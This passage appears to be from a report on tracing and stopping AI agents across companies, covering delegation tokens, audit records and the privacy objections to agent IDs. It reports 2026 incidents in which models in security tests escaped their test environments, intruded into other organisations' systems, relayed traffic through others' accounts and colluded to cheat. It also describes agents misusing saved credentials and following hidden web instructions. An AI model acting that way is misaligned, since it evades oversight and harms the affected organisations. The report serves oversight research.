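| Nested `act` claims | Its name, as recorded by the issuer | The issuer or issuers |
| Liu and colleagues' `delegation_chain` | Its identifier, and its signature if it signed | The issuer or issuers |
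| Macaroon | Only what a holder wrote in the restrictions | Nobody, by default |
| Biscuit | Only what the blocks contain; the format has no standard way to look up whose key signed a block | Nobody, by default |
| Asor's token chain | The subject and holder's key in each token, back to the first | Nobody, by default |

The last column matters to the engineer who has just stopped the battery agent. If every hand-over went through the company's authorization server, the engineer could search the server's records for tokens derived from the agent's. With offline narrowing, the agent could have created tokens for a hundred sub-agents without contacting any server. Asor's format limits the length of a chain but not the number of sub-agents each agent can have. A provider could still trace a call up the chain to the battery agent, but the company would need some other record to find the calls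 made by the agent and its sub-agents.

Asor's draft also leaves a gap in attribution. It requires the first token's signature to match a trusted key, but it does not specify whose key must sign each later token. The chain is good evidence of who delegated to whom only if each agent signed the token it passed on.

Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that a provider should not have to contact the company when it checks a token. Doing so would slow down each call, and the check would fail if the company's server was unavailable. It would also tell the company every time its agent used its permissions, and where, which Reece counts as a loss of privacy. But that information would help a company find the work of an agent it has stopped, because it would show which providers to contact.

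### Tests of two systems

Prakash designed and tested the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which builds on Biscuits. AIP works with two common protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which they use to send each other tasks. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

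In AIP, an agent's identifier is either a web address where others can find its public key or the public key itself. The second kind is for short-lived sub-agents. One of Prakash's examples shows how a token grows as agents pass it on:

1. A user's system creates a token that allows web search and email, with a budget of $5, at most three hand-overs and a life of 30 minutes.
2. An orchestrator, an agent that divides work among others, adds a block for a research agent. The block allows only search, cuts the budget to $1 and gives the purpose of the task, a query about climate policy.
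3. The research agent sends the token to a search tool, which checks every signature and restriction before it answers.
4. The research agent adds a final block with a hash of the result and the cost, $0.03.

The $1 budget is a limit on one token, and AIP does not keep a running total. An orchestrator with a $5 budget could give ten agents $1 each, and every token would pass the check.

In Prakash's tests on a laptop, checking a simple token with no hand-overs took 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of two versions of the software. A token with five hand-overs took less than a millisecond to check and was under 2.5 kilobytes, with each hand-over adding 340 to 380 bytes. Prakash also ran a real task ten times with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2.75 seconds, or 0.086% of the total. The added time and data are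 therefore weak reasons for leaving a delegation chain out of a model call.

The security test covered 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack, including using a tool outside the permitted scope, presenting an expired token and altering a token's contents. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped four of the six kinds, and a system with no signatures stopped none.

The two kinds of attack that only AIP stopped were delegating more times than the token allowed and leaving the purpose of a delegation blank. Both break rules that AIP introduced and ordinary JWTs don't have. The test therefore shows that the software enforces its own rules, but it provides little evidence of how AIP handles attacks Prakash did not anticipate. AIP also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it has permission to use, and someone who copies a token can replay it until it expires.

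*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested a longer chain in an invented medical insurance claim. A client starts the claim, which passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer needs to know that the hospital's agent sent the request and that the claim is still within the limits set by the patient's agent.

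The researchers compared four versions of the system. The first had no added protection. The second added a signed statement about the agent making the current request. The third added HMAC-protected evidence of the original permission, and the fourth added a signature on every request. They then tried 15 attacks, such as impersonating the sender, changing the payment and resending an old request.

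The system rejected 14 of them. In the other, the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the hand-over from the patient's agent to the hospital's. The delegation-path check accepted the change because it compared only the agents' names and order, not their permissions. Donno and colleagues tested this check in isolation. To get such a change through the full system, an outsider would also have needed the secret key.

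All the components that created or checked the evidence shared one HMAC key, much like the services that check a macaroon. A separate experiment gave the hospital's agent this shared key. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the HMAC with the shared key, and signed the new request with its own key. The request passed every check, including those of the insurer's application.

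This result also matters for tracing. The HMAC proved that somebody with the shared key had written the record, but not that the patient's agent had agreed to its contents. If a manufacturer, its sub-agents and its providers shared a key in the same way, any of them could falsify the record of who started a job. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the first agent's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own hand-over, or using tokens whose permissions intermediaries can narrow but not widen. The signatures Liu and colleagues propose would do the second.

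The fullest version of the system took a median of 5.11 milliseconds to process a claim, versus 0.02 milliseconds for the unprotected version, and the data sent grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. These times exclude network delays. The agents also knew the route in advance, whereas a real agent may choose its sub-agents as it goes. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could use the chain to find an agent's outstanding work after the agent had stopped.

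### Does the chain lead to one running agent?

The main objection to relying on these standards is that a chain of permissions can identify the user, the account and the software without identifying which copy of the agent made the call. If every copy of the manufacturer's research agent uses the identifier `supplier-research`, the token in the example leads to all of them, including those doing approved work.

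AIMS leaves open whether an identifier should cover a whole service or one running process. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, but they define an agent as a workload, which could mean either. Under their draft, the evidence that the issuing system collects when an agent starts can determine which identifier the agent gets. A company could therefore tell copies apart by giving each its own identifier, such as `supplier-research/8f41c2`.

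Even copies that share an identifier can have different keys, because SPIFFE can create a new key for each credential. A provider could record which key signed each request, and the company could record which process had each key. But the keys change whenever the credentials do, so the company would need a complete list of the keys the stopped agent had used.

Other industry groups recommend giving agents separate identities by default. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, bound to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving each agent instance its own cryptographic identity when it starts, with a token limited to its task. AIP also gives short-lived sub-agents their own keys, which serve as their identifiers.

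Creating an identity for every instance may be hard. Prakash argues that SPIFFE needs too much dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents, although the paper's benchmarks do not measure this. Kasselman and colleagues consider SPIFFE a proven way to issue short-lived credentials automatically, and say that any such system must cope with workloads that start and stop constantly. In February 2026, NCCoE asked the public whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisations.

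Separate identities would not solve the problem of trust between companies. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets one organisation check a chain of narrowing permissions that began in another, without contacting that organisation, while also letting permissions be withdrawn and audit records be shared. Software can distribute the public keys, but somebody still has to confirm which company each key belongs to. Reece thinks companies can do this once, at first contact, and build on it afterwards.

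A reader from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, raised a broader version of this objection in a comment on NIST's August post. The commenter argued that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that runs it, including its staff, servers and key management, and that every other organisation in the chain adds more people and systems to trust. The commenter concluded that agents need a new foundation based on cryptographic links between agents, people and permissions. New identifiers would still require trust in whoever issued them, though they might make it easier to check who that is.

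An agent can also bypass the chain. If the battery agent finds Priya's saved login on the machine and uses it to call a provider, the provider attributes the call to Priya and never receives a delegation token. Reece's requirements depend on the agent having no such alternative, so the company has to keep other credentials out of its reach. A plain API key at any hop would have much the same effect.

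Even if the chain is complete, the provider may not keep it. To protect privacy, Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's ID or a hash of it rather than the full token. Where privacy requires it, they also prefer opaque tokens, whose contents a service can learn only by querying the authorization server. A provider that logged only a hash could not search for `supplier-research` at 12:01 unless it had stored the agent's identifier separately. Otherwise, the company would have to send it the IDs of all the tokens derived from the agent's token.

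If the battery agent had its own identifier and the provider stored it, job 3 would be easy to attribute. But the provider could not tell from the token that the agent had stopped. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a sub-agent can continue after its parent changes plans, so checking the call that started the work is not enough. The sub-agent can keep sending filings to the provider until 12:50 unless somebody withdraws its token.

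## The case for keeping records that investigators can join up later

A delegation token helps a provider decide whether to accept a call, but it soon expires, and the provider may keep only a hash of it. To find out a week later what the battery agent did, an investigator needs longer-lasting records from several companies and a way to match them. Some engineers consider this the main reason to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, suggests that the most compelling reason may be to help decide who is liable when something goes wrong, for example when an agent books a trip that exceeds its user's budget.

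*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the IETF, sets out a design for records that investigators can join up later. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents could have made the mistake, so the user doesn't know which company to ask for a refund.

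Each company probably has a log, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that traditional logs typically record only the final event, such as "payment executed", without linking it to the user's request, the approvals or the hand-overs between agents. Permissions can also change during a long task. If an agent manages a factory's orders for several weeks, a manager might raise its spending limit on Tuesday and lower it on Friday. An auditor who finds a large order needs to know what the limit was when the agent placed it.

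### What each participant records

Under the design, every participant keeps its own records, and requests carry shared identifiers that link them. Participants can also add attestations, or register their records in a log that nobody can quietly alter, to give a sceptical outsider more reason to believe them. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record:

- An interaction record covers what passed between a user and an agent, such as prompts, answers, approvals and refusals.
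- An action record covers something an agent did to another system, such as an API call.
- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, for what, and within what limits.
- An authorization transition record shows a change in permissions, such as an approval, an expiry or a revocation.

The user's software creates interaction records, and the agent creates delegation records and records of its own actions. A tool or service records each request it receives. Its record should describe the request as it arrived, even if the agent reported sending something different.

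In the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz use for illustration, the delegation record for the battery agent's hand-over to its sub-agent in job 3 might look like this, with the times simplified:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-7",
  "trace_id": "trace-b7",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "11:50",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "supplier-research" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "filings-reader" },
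  "scope": ["summarise_filings"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "12:50" }
}
```

`event_id` identifies this record. `trace_id` is the same in every record from the same workflow, and `parent_id` points to the event that led to this one, here Priya's original request. The remaining fields show that the battery agent allowed the sub-agent to request summaries of filings until 12:50. The record itself doesn't grant permission, so the sub-agent still needs a token.

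### Following a trace from the bill to the original request

Each request has to carry the identifiers so that the next participant can put them in its own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this information the audit context. It contains the trace ID and parent ID, and identifies the agent making the request, the person or organisation it acts for, and the earlier participants. HTTP headers or an access token could carry the context.

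Suppose the manufacturer receives a bill for filings that the provider summarised after noon, when the battery agent had already stopped. These four records, all with the trace ID `trace-b7`, would explain one of the charges:

| Record | Created by | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1`, 09:00 | The company's chat software | None | Priya asks the battery agent to research suppliers |
| `del-7`, 11:50 | The battery agent | `int-1` | The sub-agent may have filings summarised until 12:50 |
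| `act-31`, 12:20 | The sub-agent | `del-7` | The sub-agent sends filing 212 to the provider |
| `srv-904`, 12:20 | The provider | `act-31` | The provider receives filing 212 and returns a summary |

An investigator would start with the provider's record of the charge and search the company's records for the same trace ID. They would then follow the parent IDs from the provider's record to the sub-agent's request, then to the delegation, and finally to Priya. They would learn that the sub-agent had stayed within its permissions, and that the charges arose because nobody had withdrawn those permissions at noon.

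The investigator can also compare the two companies' records. If the provider recorded 300 filings and the sub-agent recorded sending 200, at least one company's records are incomplete or false.

A trace ID can distinguish between running copies of an agent, which may share an agent identifier under Kasselman and colleagues' draft. It refers to a particular piece of work, so two copies researching different suppliers would normally have different trace IDs. However, one workflow can include several agents. If a planning agent had started both the battery agent and an approved pricing agent, all three would share a trace ID, and a provider that stopped everything under it would stop the approved work too. The parent IDs would separate the two branches if every agent had recorded them correctly.

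No central system links the records while the agents work, so the links exist only if each participant records the context and passes it on. A trace ID is just a string, and any company that receives one could attach it to an unrelated request. Putting the context in a signed token makes this harder, because the authorization server's signature covers the trace ID.

Many model calls don't use such tokens, though. When Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated their plans in May 2026, an engineer named Sweeney asked for guidance on how a delegation chain should work when one hand-over relies on an API key, a cookie or a custom session token. A trace ID can be sent alongside an API key, and OpenAI's optional request header could already carry it. But the key would then be the only proof of who sent the request, and a company's agents may share one key.

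### What Trace Context already does

Software engineers already join records in this way to find faults. When someone opens a page in an online shop, the shop's main program may call separate programs for stock, prices and delivery dates. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a `traceparent` header that accompanies each call. It contains a 32-character trace ID for the whole operation and a 16-character ID for the step that made the call. If the page takes ten seconds to load, an engineer can collect all the records with that trace ID and see which program took most of that time.

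The same header on a model call could show that a step in the battery agent's work led to the sub-agent's request. It would not show who the agents were, whom they acted for or what they were allowed to do. Monitoring products can add their own data in a second header, but they have no common format for these details.

Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat Trace Context as a possible basis and want to extend it with identity, delegation and permissions. They have not settled on a format, but suggest either a set of new headers, such as `Audit-Actor` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`, or a single header that holds everything. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF meeting on the subject, Kühlewind (2026) listed a data model for the records as the only entirely new thing the work would need. The rest would adapt existing standards.

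An engineer debugging a shop's software also has little reason to suspect the shop's own logs, but an auditor may be investigating the company that wrote them.

### Why an agent's own record is weak evidence

According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot provide "non-repudiation" to a third party. Non-repudiation means that whoever made a record cannot plausibly deny it later.

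The company that runs an agent usually controls the agent's program, log and signing key, so after an incident it could delete an embarrassing record, or write a more flattering one and sign it with the same key. The log could also be wrong by accident, for example if the agent recorded a request as sent just before the connection failed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate auditing service to collect the records and sign them with its own key. Running the agent and the recorder in one process would be simpler, but the agent's operator could then tamper with both. Agents could also keep their own records and exchange them over their existing connections, but this would also require more trust in each operator.

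The provider's records are a useful check because the agent's operator doesn't control them. The check fails if the provider refuses to record what happened or if all the participants collude, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design solves neither problem.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) offers another way to expose tampering, as part of a proposed protocol for agents. Each record an agent creates contains a hash of that agent's previous record. If someone removes or changes a record in the middle of the sequence, the hash in the next record no longer matches, and the proposal requires auditors to treat the break as evidence of forgery or omission. It also requires every request to carry one ID for the agent and another for the accountable person or organisation, and services must refuse a request that has only the agent's ID.

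A chain of hashes protects its last records less well, because someone could delete them and leave a shorter chain with no visible break. An operator with the signing key could also rebuild the entire chain. Other companies could detect either change if they had kept hashes from the original, and Hood's design sends each hash out in a header.

### What attestation proves about a machine

A record is more convincing if an auditor knows which software produced it. For this, Kühlewind and Birkholz rely mainly on RATS, short for Remote Attestation Procedures, an architecture that the IETF published in 2023 with Birkholz as one of its authors. It lets a distant party check a machine without simply taking the operator's word for it. In a typical case, it works like this:

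1. As the machine starts, a protected component, such as a security chip, receives digests of the software that the machine loads.
2. The chip signs these digests with a private key that never leaves it. The signed result is called evidence.
3. A separate service, the verifier, checks the signature. The chip's manufacturer supplies an endorsement, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
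4. The verifier compares the digests with reference values, which are the digests of approved software.
5. The verifier signs its conclusion, called an attestation result. The provider or auditor who receives it decides whether it is good enough.

The verifier also needs to know that the evidence is recent. Otherwise, an operator could save good evidence on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again. Verifiers often prevent this by sending a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs.

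An agent's record can contain the evidence, the attestation result, a reference to either, or a note that no evidence is available. With good evidence attached to the delegation record, an auditor could learn that the battery agent's machine had loaded the approved version of the agent's program, with the approved settings, before the agent started its sub-agent. This would be strong evidence that nobody had installed a doctored version overnight.

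Kühlewind and Birkholz also use "attestation" for much weaker statements, including an agent's own signature on an account of what it did, so an auditor has to check which kind a record contains. The verifier may also be faulty or dishonest. Where that risk matters, they recommend checking the evidence again against independent reference values and endorsements.

Even perfect hardware evidence would not show who instructed the agent. The digests cover the program the machine loaded, and the agent's instructions arrive later as ordinary text. The digests would be the same whether Priya asked the agent to contact suppliers, a thief did so with Priya's password, or the agent read a hidden instruction on a supplier's website.

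The interaction records could fill part of this gap, because they contain the prompts and approvals. If Priya had signed an approval with a personal key, an auditor would have good evidence that the order came from Priya or someone with access to that key. The reasons for the agent's own choices are harder to establish. The records can include a model's written reasoning if the model outputs it, but that text may not accurately explain why the model acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz list the alignment of the underlying model among the problems their design does not solve.

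The battery agent's attestation would also cover only the machine that ran its program. The model that summarised the filings ran on the provider's hardware, which the provider would have to attest to separately.

### What a transparency log proves about a record

Attestation doesn't stop someone from deleting a genuine record later. To address this, Kühlewind and Birkholz turn to SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs that Birkholz also helped write. Its original purpose was to document digital supply chains, for example to show where a piece of software came from.

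A transparency log only allows additions. The recorder signs a record and sends it to the service that runs the log. The service adds the record and returns a signed receipt that ties it to a position in the log. If the manufacturer later changed the expiry time in `del-7` from 12:50 to 12:00, to suggest that the sub-agent had broken its limits, the altered record would no longer match the receipt. The log must also show every auditor the same history, so its operator cannot give a regulator one version and a customer another.

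A company can keep prompts and business documents private by registering only a hash of each record and storing the content elsewhere. It also has to preserve that content, because an investigator can't use the hash without something to compare it with.

The receipt proves that the record existed when the service registered it, but not that the record is true. The log preserves false records as securely as accurate ones, and it can't reveal an event that nobody registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want participants to register important records before the records leave the system that created them, or as soon as the network allows. Any records held only in the battery agent's memory at noon would have been lost, but a separate recorder would have kept whatever it had already received.

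### Using the records after a shutdown

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe auditing as "inherently post-hoc", meaning it lets an auditor prove afterwards what happened. They accept that someone might use the same records to control agents in real time, but place this outside the draft's scope. A provider could therefore adopt the whole design and still have no procedure for stopping a job when the agent that started it shuts down. The design includes a record type for revocation, but this only documents the decision, which somebody has to carry out by other means.

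The records could still help the engineer at 12:01, because participants may create them as events happen. If the battery agent had sent its records to a separate store, the engineer could search it for `trace-b7` and get a list of places to look. An action record would list the second provider, which received the contracts at 11:58, and the delegation record would list the sub-agent and when its permissions expire. For the pricing question, the agent's record would list only the relay. There might also be a record of the agent renting a server for the open-weights model, but no provider would have records of the letters the model drafted there.

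The company would then have to ask each recipient to search for the trace ID. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest an optional standard for such searches, which would let auditors look up records by workflow, agent, principal or period. Access would require authorisation, so the company might need an agreement with the provider before the incident. To protect privacy, the company might have replaced the list of agents with a meaningless code before the request left its network. It would still have the key to that code in its own store, so it could tell the provider which code to search for.

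After a shutdown, investigators can use the records to check how well it worked. If the company withdrew the sub-agent's token at 12:02 and the provider recorded the sub-agent's last request at 12:09, the withdrawal took effect after seven minutes. The company could see how many filings the model processed in that time and dispute the charges. It could also identify the suppliers that the agent had contacted without approval and write to them. The absence of later records would be weaker evidence that all the work had stopped, since someone might have stopped recording.

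### The proposal at the IETF

In May 2026, Kühlewind and Birkholz asked other engineers for comments on a proposed IETF working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Birkholz (2026) shared its draft charter with the attestation group in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Under the charter, the AUDIT group would produce an architecture, data formats, extensions to existing protocols and advice on deployment, but not auditing policies or compliance rules. Thomas Fossati, an early reader, saw a lot of overlap with at least four existing groups, which he called both good and bad, and advised the pair to tell those groups about the plan.

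On 22 May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, the format it uses for an initial discussion of a new topic. The session would last up to two hours, with about 100 people expected, and its stated aim was to form a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, without giving a reason in the request's public history. According to the IETF, though, three of the five BoFs at its July meeting in Vienna were about how AI agents communicate and coordinate.

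AUDIT got its session in November at the next meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco. The IETF's agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to introduce the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Three other speakers then had five minutes each for examples: one on end users, one on companies that set up cloud services, and one on auditing audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the group's scope and charter, followed by questions to the room.

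The answers to such questions do not settle the matter. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), from a related session in July, describes the show of hands there as non-binding, with any consensus to be confirmed on the mailing list. It is not yet clear whether the IETF will form an AUDIT working group. The architecture remains an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and the September version expires on 11 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

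## The case against requiring agent identifiers

Opponents worry that mandatory identifiers would expose people who use agents and give governments and companies power over them. If investigators can link the records of an agent's work, so can other people. Flanagan raised this concern in December 2026, after the IETF meeting in San Francisco where engineers discussed AUDIT. Opponents also doubt that the most dangerous agents would carry identifiers.

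### What linked activity reveals about a person

Websites and data brokers already track what people do online, but Flanagan argues that agents could reveal more, because people tell an agent what they want and which conditions it has to meet. Visits to airline websites show that somebody is thinking about flying. Their instructions to an agent might also show that the flight has to suit a medical condition, stay under a certain price, and get them to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

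No airline or hotel needs all of this information. But if the agent used the same identifier everywhere, anyone who obtained several companies' records could combine them. Flanagan's other examples include someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and someone who wants to know whether they can afford to retire.

Flanagan accepts that a service can identify a piece of software as an agent without identifying its user. But the information that services exchange to trust the agent could identify the user anyway. A service may not need that information, because it can check that somebody authorised an agent's action without learning who that person was.

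Identifiers could also expose companies' secrets. In the noon example, one provider has the contracts, a relay has the pricing question and another provider has the company filings. Each already sees the text it has to process, but without an identifier, an outsider would struggle to tell that the three jobs belong together. If all three carried the battery agent's ID, someone with access to the records could work out that the manufacturer was looking for a new battery supplier, which its current supplier would want to know.

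Chan and colleagues concede many of these risks in their 2024 proposal for AI IDs. An identifier alone doesn't reveal anything about the user, but the times and details in an incident report might. A deployer might keep a database that links each ID to a user account. Hackers could steal this database, or a government could force the deployer to hand over users' names.

Services might also use IDs to rank people. A shop that found more fraud among agents active at night might refuse them all, turning away honest night-shift workers too. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that a service could discriminate unjustly even if the activity pattern did cause the fraud.

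A long-lived assistant would be especially easy to track. Other parties could record its ID at every encounter, much as companies use cookies to track people across websites, and learn its user's preferences. Advertisers could then try to make the assistant recommend their products, and political groups could use it to influence how its user votes. The user might have no practical way to opt out, because anyone whose agent lacked an ID would be at a severe disadvantage if agents with IDs came to deal mainly with each other.

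### What an issuer would need to know

The risk of government control grows if an agent has to pass a safety check before it can get an ID. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the information it can use, so a thorough inspector would want to see all three. A personal assistant's information could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The inspector would have this information about millions of people in one searchable collection.

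Independent courts and a free press might stop governments from abusing an ID requirement in some countries, but many people live in countries without these protections. A government could, for example, refuse an ID to a journalist's AI assistant. If most services turned away agents without IDs, the journalist would lose access to much of the internet.

The 2024 design has no such check, but Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer or auditor could search an agent's history for hidden instructions and add a certificate to its ID. They acknowledge that whoever does the search would see the whole history. They suggest that the auditor could instead test how the agent behaves and link the results to its ID.

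Another way to limit government control would be to require full IDs only for the agents of companies and public bodies, much as governments inspect airlines and restaurants. A personal agent would show only its user's account name and perhaps its model version, and investigators would need a court order to learn more. This would protect the contents of personal agents, but a permanent account name would let services link everything a person's agents did. An ID that changed with each session would reveal less.

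### Designs that reveal less

Several technical and legal designs could reduce these risks. They differ in how much tracing power they give up.

With selective disclosure, an agent shows each recipient only some of the information in its ID. Chan and colleagues suggest, for example, that only government authorities might see who the user is. One common method works like this:

1. The issuer combines each piece of information with a random number, computes a hash of each pair and signs the list of hashes.
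2. The agent sends the signed list to a provider, along with the pieces it wants to reveal and their random numbers.
3. The provider recomputes those hashes and checks that they are on the list.

The random numbers prevent the provider from guessing a hidden name, hashing it and looking for a match. In job 3, the sub-agent could use this method to hide Priya's name while proving that the battery agent had started it. The provider doesn't need Priya's name to find and stop the job, so hiding it makes tracing almost no harder. But the method does little to prevent linking, because two providers that receive the same signed list can tell that it came from the same agent. A recipient who learns the user's name can also pass it on.

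A different identifier for each service makes linking harder. Hadfield and colleagues want this for their proposed registry, but a company could also do it alone with an HMAC, the keyed hash that macaroons use:

identifier for provider B = HMAC(K, "8f41c2, provider B")

Here `8f41c2` is the battery agent's instance identifier and K is a secret key that the manufacturer keeps outside the agent. Provider B sees the same string on every request from that instance, so it can group the agent's jobs. Provider C sees a different string, and the two providers can't match the strings without K. At 12:01, the manufacturer's software recomputes both strings and sends each provider its own, so the manufacturer can still find its agent's direct calls almost as quickly as before.

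The loss is greater for people outside the company, who can't match their complaints about an agent without help. Longer chains are also harder to follow. If provider B's model passed some of the work to provider C, it could pass on only the string it had received, which was made for B. Provider C would then find no match when the manufacturer sent it the string made for C.

Different strings don't guarantee privacy, either. Two providers could still match jobs by their timing, or by a company name in the text.

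A sealed link hides the agent's origin until a court orders someone to reveal it. The manufacturer encrypts its name and the agent's original ID with an independent body's public key, and sends the result with each call. The provider stores this encrypted text but can't read it. If the police get a court order, the independent body decrypts the text with its private key. Engineers can split the private key so that, for instance, three of five institutions must cooperate to use it.

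The encryption must add fresh random data each time. Otherwise the same encrypted text would appear on every call, and providers could use it as an identifier. But the random data also prevents a provider from searching for an agent's jobs by their sealed links, so the provider would need a separate identifier to find them.

Sealed links preserve most of an investigator's ability to trace an agent, but they delay the trace, perhaps by days. That might be acceptable when investigating scam calls, but not if the agent is still running. A provider also can't tell whether the encrypted text contains a real name or nonsense, unless the design includes a way to prove that the name is real. And sealing offers little protection from a government that controls its courts.

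The simplest safeguard is to require IDs only for high-stakes actions, as Chan and colleagues recommend. A person could then search for housing or read about an illness without an ID. Tracing would be as powerful as before for the actions the rule covers, but jobs like the battery agent's contracts would still carry no ID. A rule designed for shutdown could instead cover jobs that continue after the caller disconnects, such as background jobs and batches. Providers already handle these separately, so they would know when to ask for an ID.

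### Would the most dangerous agents carry IDs?

An ID is useless if an agent doesn't carry it, however well it protects privacy. Careful companies would label their agents, keep good records and respond when a provider contacted them, but criminals would not. A legal requirement might therefore mostly burden the operators of agents that are already fairly easy to stop, and miss the agents that most need stopping.

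Recent attacks support this argument. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally written for authorised security testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

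Attackers can avoid an ID requirement by running an open-weights model on their own server, where there is no model provider to ask for an ID. They can also buy access from an illegal reseller, in which case the provider sees their calls as part of the reseller's traffic. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent framework.

The NCSC also said that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, although future frameworks may be stealthier. An opponent of IDs could reasonably conclude that organisations should spend their money on basic security, which works regardless of who is attacking.

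### How people noticed and traced the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents give some evidence of how organisations identify an agent that has no identifier.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from a large number of security alerts. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But it couldn't identify the model responsible, or tell whether that model was hosted or open-weights.

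Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. Hugging Face had good evidence of what the agent had done, but OpenAI had the records that showed whose agent it was.

Hugging Face could have used an ID on the agent's requests to find out whom to call. But the models had left their test environment by a route OpenAI didn't intend, so an ID that OpenAI normally added to outgoing requests might have been missing. The models also relayed some traffic through somebody else's account, so anyone who traced that account would have reached the wrong person.

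Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

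IDs in those organisations' logs would probably not have alerted anyone, because nobody there was looking for an intruder. After Anthropic's warning, each organisation could have searched for the ID to find what the model had accessed. But Anthropic believed the test machines had no internet access, so it had no obvious reason to label requests leaving them.

Even the company that runs an agent may be slow to notice a problem. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that models in cybersecurity tests had begun colluding to cheat. Even with identifiers in place, no one would have known to send a stop order during those weeks.

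### Slowing down agents without IDs

Supporters of IDs reply that services can discourage agents from going without one, for instance through the request limits that Chan and colleagues suggest. A telephone company might allow an unidentified agent ten calls a day. A scammer who wanted to make ten thousand calls would then have to get an ID, open many accounts or spread the calls over 1,000 days.

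Requiring identifiers gives services some power over agents that need a telephone line, a payment or a hosted model. It does much less against an attacker who breaks in through a security flaw, because the attacker doesn't need the service's permission. Attackers might also borrow other people's IDs. Chan and colleagues think that owners would hesitate to lend an ID, because the borrower could ruin its reputation. But an owner could use the ID to buy something for someone else. They compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to prevent.

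Limits could also hurt honest people who run their own agents without a deployer. To help them get IDs, Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically. But an attacker could use an automatic service too. An ID from it would let a provider recognise the same agent again, but would be little evidence of whether the agent was safe.

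A website that wants to slow down unidentified agents also has to tell them apart from people. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, may help for a while, but software is getting better at passing them. In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes checking cryptographic signatures on agents' requests and letting each site apply its own rules to agents that sign. But an agent that doesn't sign could still imitate a person.

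Model providers have an easier task because they don't need to tell people from machines. The callers of their APIs are programs with accounts. A provider could refuse to start a background job unless the customer named the agent that requested it or declared that no agent was involved, though customers could lie.

Supporters can also point out that agents cause accidents, and that the people who run them usually want to help. The battery company, for example, wants its agent's jobs to stop, and an ID on each one would save it time and money. OpenAI and Anthropic were not trying to evade detection when their models entered other organisations' systems.

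A company in this position may not need a law to make it label its own agents with IDs, but it does need providers to accept the IDs, store them with the job and act on them later. The coverage argument is therefore much weaker against requiring providers to support IDs than against requiring every agent to carry one. Voluntary labeling would still miss companies that don't think about shutdown until something goes wrong.

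### What the law requires and what agents do

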